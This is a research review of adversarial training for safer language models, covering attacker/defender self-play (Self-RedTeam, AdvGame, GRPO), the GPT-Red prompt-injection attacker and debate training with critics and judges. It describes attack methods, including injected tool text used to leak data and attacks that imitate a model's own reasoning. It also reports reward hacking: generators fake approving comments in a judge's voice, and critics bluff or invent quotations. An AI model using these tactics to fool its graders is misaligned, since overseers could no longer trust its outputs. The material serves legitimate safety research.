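In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the model rewrites a request as an attack and then answers it as the defender. It can reason privately before writing in either role. Half of the original requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker tries to make the harmful ones look innocent and the harmless ones look suspicious, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

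The grader is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender earns rewards for giving harmless responses, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses the same amounts for doing the opposite. The attacker's rewards for these outcomes are reversed, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the original request's intent, and both roles earn a reward for following the required format.

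Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove a safety theorem for an idealised version of this training, in which the grader gives −1 to an unsafe response and at least 0 to a safe one. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. If it responded unsafely to even one, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. The defender could then gain by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

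The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, as its authors acknowledge, and self-play can cycle between strategies instead. The theorem also defines a safe response as one the grader rates safe, so a defender could meet its guarantee while giving harmful answers that the grader misses.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also claim that the theorem still applies when there are rewards outside the zero-sum game, which they treat as constraints on which strategies are allowed. One constraint forbids defenders from refusing harmless requests, but the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one. Such a defender may exist in theory, but a particular neural network may be unable to behave that way.

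The experiments covered five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 74% of the time before training and 37% after joint training. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time against a defender trained only on fixed attacks. On another collection, DAN, the two training methods did equally well. The success rate of attacks that adapt over several turns of conversation fell only from 76% to 66%.

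These results come from self-play combined with extra supervised training on ordinary conversations. Without that training, self-play reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 27%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on general requests fell from 37% to 21%.

Training against a changing defender made the attacks more varied. When an attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

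To check for reward hacking, Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained a model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. This model did better on 8 of 11 measures than the one trained with WildGuard. Tests with other judges also showed fewer successful attacks. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come from exploiting one grader's quirks, but they could still reflect errors that the graders share.

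### Separate models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and defender. They say that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to deploy as a defender, and that the two roles' training signals can interfere with each other. Their method, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time.

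AdvGame also avoids a zero-sum reward, under which the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly. The attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The attacker earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request, or when it answers a harmless one with a *deflection*, a response that offers safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. Gibberish earns no reward in either case.

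The attacker writes two versions of each request, the defender writes two answers to each version, and a judge model picks the better output in each pair instead of scoring outputs individually. A version that changes the request's meaning loses automatically to one that preserves it. Training then makes the winning outputs more probable. Copies of the attacker and defender write these training examples, using a running average of the weights of the models being trained instead of their latest weights.

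Paulus and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows how often attacks from three benchmarks succeeded against the resulting Qwen2.5-7B defenders.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
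| No averaged copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker roughly halved attack success on WildJailbreak, but the averaged copies and the judge's method of comparing responses mattered more on every benchmark. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, each model overfits to recent changes. An average preserves something of older versions, but it is weaker than an archive because it blends them into one model, so a tactic the learner abandons can fade from the average too.

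The version with separate scores also shows that comparing different evaluators' scores can be misleading. Its rewards looked better during training than the complete method's, but its defender did worse on the benchmarks.

The complete method left general knowledge almost unchanged. It cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a readable prompt, from 45% to 7%. It was less effective against GCG, which searches for strings that need not be readable and still succeeded 25% of the time. The Llama defender also became much less willing to help with harmless requests, answering 70% of those in WildJailbreak, down from 99%.

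### Alternating phases and harmless requests

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO reinforces responses that score above the average for their prompt, so an attacker that always fails can't improve this way.

The Microsoft team therefore trained the attacker alone first. They then alternated between training the attacker for ten steps against a frozen defender and training the defender for ten steps against a frozen attacker. During the defender's phases, half of the requests were harmless, and the defender earned reward for relevant, detailed answers to them, so it would have lost that reward by refusing everything.

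GPT-4.1 graded both sides. For each response to a harmful request, it rated from 0 to 10 how well the response matched the attacker's goal (a), how harmful it was (c) and how detailed it was (d). The attacker's main reward was

a(c + d) / 200,

and the defender received 1 minus this amount. An irrelevant response therefore scored 0 for the attacker, however harmful it was. A harmless response with full marks for relevance and detail would score 0.5, so the defender would lose half its reward for giving it.

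The attacker's success depended more on training than on willingness to attack. In conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1, an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B model achieved 59% of the harmful goals in the AdvBench test set. A version whose refusals had been removed by an earlier method, GRP-Obliteration, achieved 53%, and the trained attacker achieved 90%.

The papers report results for all three methods with a Qwen2.5-7B defender, but their measurements differ. The table shows attack success before and after training, and the share of harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark that the defender answered.

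| Method, and who measured it | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Liu, Jiang and colleagues | 28% → 16% | 86% → 49% | 39% → 22% | 95% → 96% |
| Self-RedTeam, Paulus and colleagues | 32% → 17% | 70% → 41% | 36% → 36% | 82% → 83% |
| AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues | 32% → 5% | 70% → 9% | 36% → 10% | 82% → 81% |
| GRPO with a 7B attacker, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 19% → 8% | 86% → 32% | 39% → 26% | 96% → 96% |
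| GRPO with a 14B attacker, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 19% → 5% | 86% → 21% | 39% → 24% | 96% → 94% |

AdvGame produced the largest reduction on WildJailbreak and DAN relative to the starting rate. Neither AdvGame nor Bullwinkel and colleagues' method much changed the share of harmless requests the model answered, compared with the starting model in each evaluation. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a higher share for their defender than for AdvGame's, but they took AdvGame's figure from Paulus and colleagues, in whose evaluation even the starting model answered only 82%.

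The larger attacker produced a safer defender, though each of these results comes from a single training run. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 22%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Without the attacker's head start, attack success averaged 32%, but the standard deviation rose to 17 points, so it is uncertain how much the head start helps. Switching sides after every step instead of every ten made almost no difference.

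The attacker also became repetitive and nearly always presented its request as part of a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain the defender's weaker results on DAN, whose attacks look different. They suggest training against a diverse pool of defenders.

### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI used such a pool to train GPT-Red, an attacker that specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement of the project, explains that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), describes the training loop:

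1. The system selects a task, such as searching a company's files, and one of several defenders.
2. It selects a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final attack.
4. The system checks that the attack is valid and gives the attacker no reward if it isn't.
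5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. Graders check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed the task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

The rewards usually aren't zero-sum, because a defender can complete its task and leak the data as well.

The validity checks keep the attacker from winning by unrealistic means. The attacker may change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but it can't rewrite the user's instructions or change how the defender's tools work. Programs and language models enforce these limits and sometimes also check an attack's format and length. For jailbreaks, other filters reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, as well as conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

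An attack can pass these checks and still exploit the grader. In one exercise, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The game therefore recorded a weakness in the grader as a failure by the defender. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this one.

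### Controlled self-play experiments

Before the final run, Wallace and colleagues studied self-play on tasks where an attacker tries to make a defender break a higher-priority instruction, such as an instruction never to reveal a PIN. The attacker started from an internal model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and the defender started from a smaller GPT-5-series model. Both models learned during the experiment.

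The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist that strategy. The attacker first used simple claims to override earlier instructions. Its later attacks were more elaborate and included text that imitated the defender's reasoning, so that the defender treated the text as conclusions it had already reached.

To isolate the effect of training the attacker, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three attackers: one that was frozen, one that was frozen but could test drafts on the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust to held-out attacks.

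They also tested attackers saved at different stages in training against defenders saved at different stages, which gives part of a payoff table. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved defender, including early ones. The attackers therefore seem to have kept their old skills while learning new ones, with little of the cycling that self-play can produce. An attacker trained alone did well against the defender it had practised on but worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

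Self-play with a single defender also often led to narrow attacks. With many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, the attacker had an incentive to find each one's weaknesses. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks that worked on each defender against the other eight. Many transferred poorly, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. The researchers give no comparable figures for training against a single defender, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a whole population learns together, because the defenders were frozen.

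### The final run against past models

The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a suite of OpenAI's past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues say their general method trains the attacker and defenders together, but they do not say whether the past models kept learning during this run. The dynamics seen in the controlled experiments therefore may not apply to this run.

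The run covered more varied tasks than the controlled experiments, including browsing, email, coding and attacks hidden in images. It used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), when GPT-Red found a new kind of attack, it tried variations to find the most efficient one for each situation.

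Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on a copy of a 2025 public competition in which people had attacked AI agents. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), while human attackers had succeeded in only a small share. A GPT-5.5 attacker without special training did about as well as the humans when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender. Some of GPT-Red's advantage over people therefore comes from repeated access to the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

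GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the machine's agent to cut an item's price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

### How GPT-5.6 performed

OpenAI then added attacks generated by GPT-Red to the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6. To test whether the model had learned to resist more than the attacks in its training data, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task and all the agentic coding tasks.

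The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger half of the attacks, held-out datasets and coding | Resisted more than 50% on every test, and 89% on the best |
| Replayed competition, with GPT-Red writing new attacks | Attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | Resisted all, after correction of one grading error |
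| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

Help Net Security also reports a failure rate of 0.05% on GPT-Red's own direct prompt injections, where the attack is in the user's message. General capability and the tendency to refuse harmless requests reportedly did not change.

The split between weak and strong attacks is useful because it tests whether practice on easier attacks prepares the model for harder ones. But both kinds of attack came from GPT-Red, so they may share strategies. Some errors in these tests also come from ambiguous tasks or wrong labels, so even a perfect defender may score below 100%.

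In the replayed competition, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, which made the test harder than replaying old attacks. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red. KataGo beat the attackers it had trained against but lost to new ones, so training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 would be a stricter test. Even at the reported rate, repeated attempts can succeed. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 56% of the time.

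The comparison with older models also doesn't show how much GPT-Red contributed. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in other ways besides its exposure to these attacks, and OpenAI had been adding attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2. Isolating GPT-Red's effect would require comparing two versions of GPT-5.6 that differ only in whether they trained on its attacks.

All these robustness figures come from OpenAI. It keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests with the same attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that models' resistance fell as attackers became stronger, which is a reason not to treat a result against one attacker as a fixed measure of safety.

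### How close these systems come to a league

A league needs both past versions and several players. The table compares the systems on these features and on what their experiments isolate.

| System | Past versions used in training | Players | Effect isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | None | One model in two roles | Learning opponents compared with fixed ones |
| AdvGame | Running average of each model's weights | One attacker, one defender | Attacker training, pairwise judging and averaging |
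| Bullwinkel and colleagues' GRPO method | None | One attacker, one defender | Attacker's head start and length of phases |
| GPT-Red, controlled self-play | Saved for testing | One attacker, one defender in the main comparison | Learning attacker compared with frozen ones |
| GPT-Red, final run | Earlier OpenAI models | One attacker, many defenders | None |

GPT-Red's final run comes closest to league training. Its defenders resemble AlphaStar's archive, but they are different production models rather than regular snapshots of one learner. The run has only one attacker, so it lacks AlphaStar's variety of exploiters. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks in a separate training process.

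These experiments support training against an adapting opponent, but they provide less evidence for the features that distinguish a league from simpler competitive training. None compares a defender trained against an archive of past attackers with one trained only against the latest attacker, although Vinyals and colleagues made that comparison for StarCraft players. The experiments also do not measure how much a defender gains from facing several attackers with different aims.

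## Critics that help a fixed judge

Red-teaming methods train an attacker against a defender, but the grader still has to spot every failure without help. *Debate* adds a model to help the judge. The *generator* answers a question, the *critic* argues that the answer is wrong, and the judge reads both before deciding. The judge stays frozen, so any improvement in its verdicts has to come from the critic's arguments. In league terms, the generator is the agent, the critic is an exploiter that attacks it, and the judge is the evaluator.

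Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to debate in 2018. They hoped that a judge too weak to check an answer could still follow an argument about it, and that true answers would be easier to defend than false ones. Anthropic's debate training in 2023 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported that judges became more accurate on reading comprehension questions. The debaters had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them.

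Unaided judges remain easy to fool. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdicts do not reliably track correctness when the model trains against them without reference answers.

### Splitting the judge's votes

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained generators and critics on mathematics problems. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, then votes eight times independently on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic's is one minus that fraction.

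If the generator gets 6 of the 8 votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. If the critique had won two more votes, each would have received 0.5. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game works like a zero-sum one.

This rule doesn't use the true answer, so a wrong solution that wins 6 of the 8 votes also earns 0.75. Taking eight votes reduces random variation but doesn't correct the judge's blind spots.

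After training, developers keep only the generator's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of the facts. The critic may even lie, as long as its pressure improves the generator's answers.

### Measuring the judge against the truth

The generator and critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the baseline, the judge read the solution with no critique. Kenton and colleagues hid the correct answers from training in both set-ups and used them only to measure the results. A third set-up used the correct answers as the reward, to show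 roughly how well training could go with a perfect evaluator.

They defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

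Suppose a judge sees 100 answers, of which 70 are correct. The table gives three invented cases.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Generator's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Fooled by the generator | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Misled by the critic | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.15 | 43% | 0.21 |

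The judge in the second row has almost stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and its MCC has fallen by two thirds, but its accuracy is still 72% because most of the answers are correct. A high rate of catching wrong answers isn't enough either. The judge in the third row rejects nearly everything, and its MCC is also low.

### What the critic changed

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy on held-out problems peaked early and then declined, as in the overoptimisation experiments of 2022. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, the reward rose less, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

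| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Before rounding, debate gained 2.11 percentage points out of a possible 4.67, so it recovered about 45% of the gap. That percentage is uncertain because the upper figure comes from a single run. If another run had peaked one point lower, the share would have been 57%, and if it had peaked one point higher, 37%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

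The stability probably matters more than the two points. Developers who have no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't know when to stop training the baseline. Training past the peak did much less harm with debate. Debate took longer to peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the generator and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

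The baseline generator used crude tricks, writing fake comments from the judge or from a critic that had found no errors. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left in a pile after lunch. The generator wrongly assumed that the last letter to arrive would always come first, and answered 128 instead of 704. It then added approving remarks in the voices of the judge and the critic, and the real judge accepted the answer. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the judge increasingly repeated the generator's reasoning.

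With a critic present, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the impersonations did not become dominant. In one debate, the generator found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a boundary value was possible. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that, at that value, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In another, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution to a logarithm problem, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

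The critic was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because it got no reward for conceding a correct answer. A prompt to give the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. The reward also overrode the generator's prompt. When the generator was prompted to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower, then rose to about the usual peak.

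### A weaker judge and an extra round

If a judge can't solve the problems itself, it has to rely more on the debate. To test this, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. They then compared three versions: the judge alone, the judge with a critique, and the judge with a critique followed by a rebuttal from the generator.

The judge became unreliable fastest on its own, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when a rebuttal was added. The generators' accuracy was lowest with the judge alone and highest with the rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the generator trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained under the standard judge with only a critique. The rebuttal did not help under the standard judge, whose verdicts had stayed reliable without it.

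The arguments got worse. The critic often bluffed the weakened judge by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the question. The generator's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge examined the mathematics more closely than it had without the rebuttals, possibly because a bluff is much less persuasive when the other side can reply.

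### When the critic can help

A critic helps a judge only if it has information the judge lacks and the judge uses that information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines these two requirements without training any models, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree with the generator's answer. In the comparison condition, the generator argued for its answer unopposed.

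A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge reported the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Neither condition held in either pair, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat the rule as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

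DeepMind's experiments suggest that a critic can learn to detect errors and still have trouble convincing a judge of them. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers and rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to classify them reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have changed too little in response to the critiques, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from.

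### The critic's own judge hacking

The stable results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more, and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the generator writes, training doesn't reward correct solutions more than incorrect ones.

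The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic could reason privately at any length, but it lost reward in proportion to how far its visible critique exceeded the limit. The main debate runs behaved similarly under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game, while the generator's accuracy remained stable.

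The limit reduces how far the critic can exploit the judge's bias toward length, but it doesn't remove that bias. It also leaves other weaknesses open, such as a tendency to accept confidently worded claims. The judge was already instructed to ignore persuasive language.

A short critique may also leave out something the judge needs. Pointing out a wrong sign takes a sentence, but explaining why a proof misses a case may take several paragraphs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limit could stop a critic from explaining subtle errors. They also consider judge hacking the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Choosing the restriction is easier in mathematics, where developers can use known answers to detect a collapse in accuracy. For essays or research plans, they might see only that the critic was winning, which could mean either that it was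 hacking the judge or that the work was bad.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem and shows that a few wrong verdicts by the judge can lead to a large error in what the model learns. It also finds cases where an adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

### Better answers under a misled judge

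A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a similar design but a different outcome. One Qwen3-30B-A3B model played both generator and critic on competition problems from the MATH dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose throughout training. It ended between the accuracy of a generator trained with the judge alone and that of one trained on correct answers. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

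The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for example by calling it incomplete or below the standard of a proof. In a longer, four-turn version of the game, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues attributed this behavior to the fact that the critic always gained from a rejection and always went last.

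Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training compares several solutions to the same problem. In the third row of the invented table, the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. Most correct answers are rejected, but they still get more reward on average than wrong ones, so training makes them more common. This works only while the judge accepts correct answers sufficiently more often than wrong ones. In DeepMind's runs without a word limit, the critic seems to have become so dominant that this gap was too small.

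| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough that the model had much to learn | Mostly within the model's ability at the start |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, roughly 550 words |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct answers |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose, then levelled off | Rose |

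Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its dataset and judge the solutions well, which they think is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' model still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and trained all the weights.

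The critic's incentives make this explanation plausible. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that never misleads the judge can win only 5% of debates, so misleading the judge is almost the only way to win more. In DeepMind's experiment, about a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak, so an accurate critic had more errors to find.

But critique length could also explain the difference. The Qwen critic's length limit was several times higher, and DeepMind's critic also took over when it could write freely. Neither team varied problem difficulty and the length limit separately. The Qwen results also come from a single random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

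### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Developers could avoid some of these problems by using a frozen critic, which can't learn new ways to mislead the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this without training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. It imitated training the generator by choosing the solution the judge rated highest out of several, and imitated training the critic by choosing the most damaging of several critiques. The main tests covered 28 programming, logic and formal proof problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker open-weight model as the judge.

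On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing stronger critiques had no further measurable effect, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. The two results may differ because of how strongly each generator was optimized. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form another fixed evaluator, which may work when a generator chooses among ten answers but fail when the generator can adapt to it over a long training run. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic may make a difference only once the generator has begun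 to exploit the prompted critic.

### What a league would add

DeepMind's two debaters shared one set of weights, so they could also share blind spots. If the model wrongly treats a theorem as applicable to a problem, the generator will use the theorem and the critic may miss the error. A league could add critics that started from other models.

The experiment also didn't train agents against past versions, although the earlier noughts-and-crosses experiment had found that doing so made training for debate more stable. Kenton and colleagues did check for cycling by matching generators against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear cycles. The matched versions were at most 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

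Since the judge is not updated during training, a bluff that works on it once can keep working for the rest of the run. A league could save the critic's successful bluffs and train the judge to reject them, but this would require trusted answers to tell those bluffs from valid criticism.

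## Collapse, disengagement and collusion

Competitive training can break down in several ways without cycling. For example, when DeepMind's critic began winning almost every debate, the generator's reward hardly depended on what it wrote.

### When one side always wins

*Disengagement* occurs when one side wins so consistently that neither gets a useful learning signal. Let s be the learner's lead in skill over its opponent. On the Elo model, apart from a change of scale, the learner wins with probability

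σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, a small gain in skill raises the expected reward in proportion to the slope of this curve:

σ′(s) = e^(−s) / (1 + e^(−s))² = σ(s)(1 − σ(s)).

The slope is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when the learner wins 99% of the time, so the same improvement produces a signal about 25 times weaker. The formula is symmetric, so an opponent that wins 1% of its matches gets an equally weak signal.

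The signal also becomes harder to observe. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker that writes 16 attacks per target and learns by comparing their results. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the attacker learns nothing from them. The last column of the table shows how often that would happen if results were independent.

| Learner's win rate | Skill lead s | Slope | Groups of 16 with identical results |
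|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 85% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.001 | 98% |

Balduzzi and colleagues use the same logistic curve to explain why training stalls against a fixed, much weaker opponent but not in self-play, where the two sides are always evenly matched. Training an agent against an evaluator does not ensure that the two stay evenly matched.

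The curve also bears on Bricman's assumption that an agent can learn from an evaluator slightly ahead of it. The signal fades gradually as the evaluator's lead grows, so the lead has no sharp limit. If training needs at least a tenth of the maximum slope, the evaluator can win up to about 97% of the time. Graded rewards can allow a larger lead, because losing attempts then differ in score. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker auxiliary rewards for this purpose, since successful attacks were rare early in training.

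### Handicapping the stronger side

Researchers in evolutionary computing encountered disengagement long before anyone trained language models this way. In 1990, Hillis evolved sorting networks, which sort lists through a fixed sequence of comparisons, against lists that evolved to be hard to sort. The networks were better than those evolved against random lists, but later researchers using such *co-evolution* ran into cycling, over-specialisation and disengagement.

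Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, designed simple games with numbers to study these failures. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, adapted one of them. Their version had two evolving populations of 25 players, called hosts and parasites. Each player was a string of 100 bits, and the player with more ones won. Mutations produced ones 50% of the time in hosts and 75% of the time in parasites.

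In a typical run, the parasites pulled ahead until every parasite beat every host. All players on a side then had the same score, so selection could not favor any of them over the others. Both populations lost ones until they averaged what random mutation alone would produce, about 50 ones for hosts and 75 for parasites. One such spell lasted 250 generations and ended by chance.

A similar decline seems possible in neural networks, even though they don't mutate at random. When the contest stops providing a signal, any remaining reward terms, such as a bonus for correct format, determine what training changes.

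Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to stop rewarding parasites for winning as often as possible. If x is a parasite's number of wins as a fraction of the best parasite's, its reward becomes

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ².

A parasite's score is highest when x, its number of wins as a fraction of the best parasite's, equals λ. With λ = 1, more wins always earn a higher score. With λ = 0.75, the parasites that score highest win three quarters as often as the best one. When the researchers repeated the run with the same random seed and switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, the long disengagement disappeared. Both populations also ended up better than either would have been alone.

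An earlier paper, *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), tested a larger imbalance, in which chance alone gave parasites 87.5 ones. With the ordinary reward, the populations disengaged immediately and permanently. With a reward that was highest when hosts won a quarter of the time, every run stayed engaged. The graphs in both papers show runs chosen as typical, and the game is deliberately trivial, so these results are better evidence for the mechanism than for how much it would help elsewhere.

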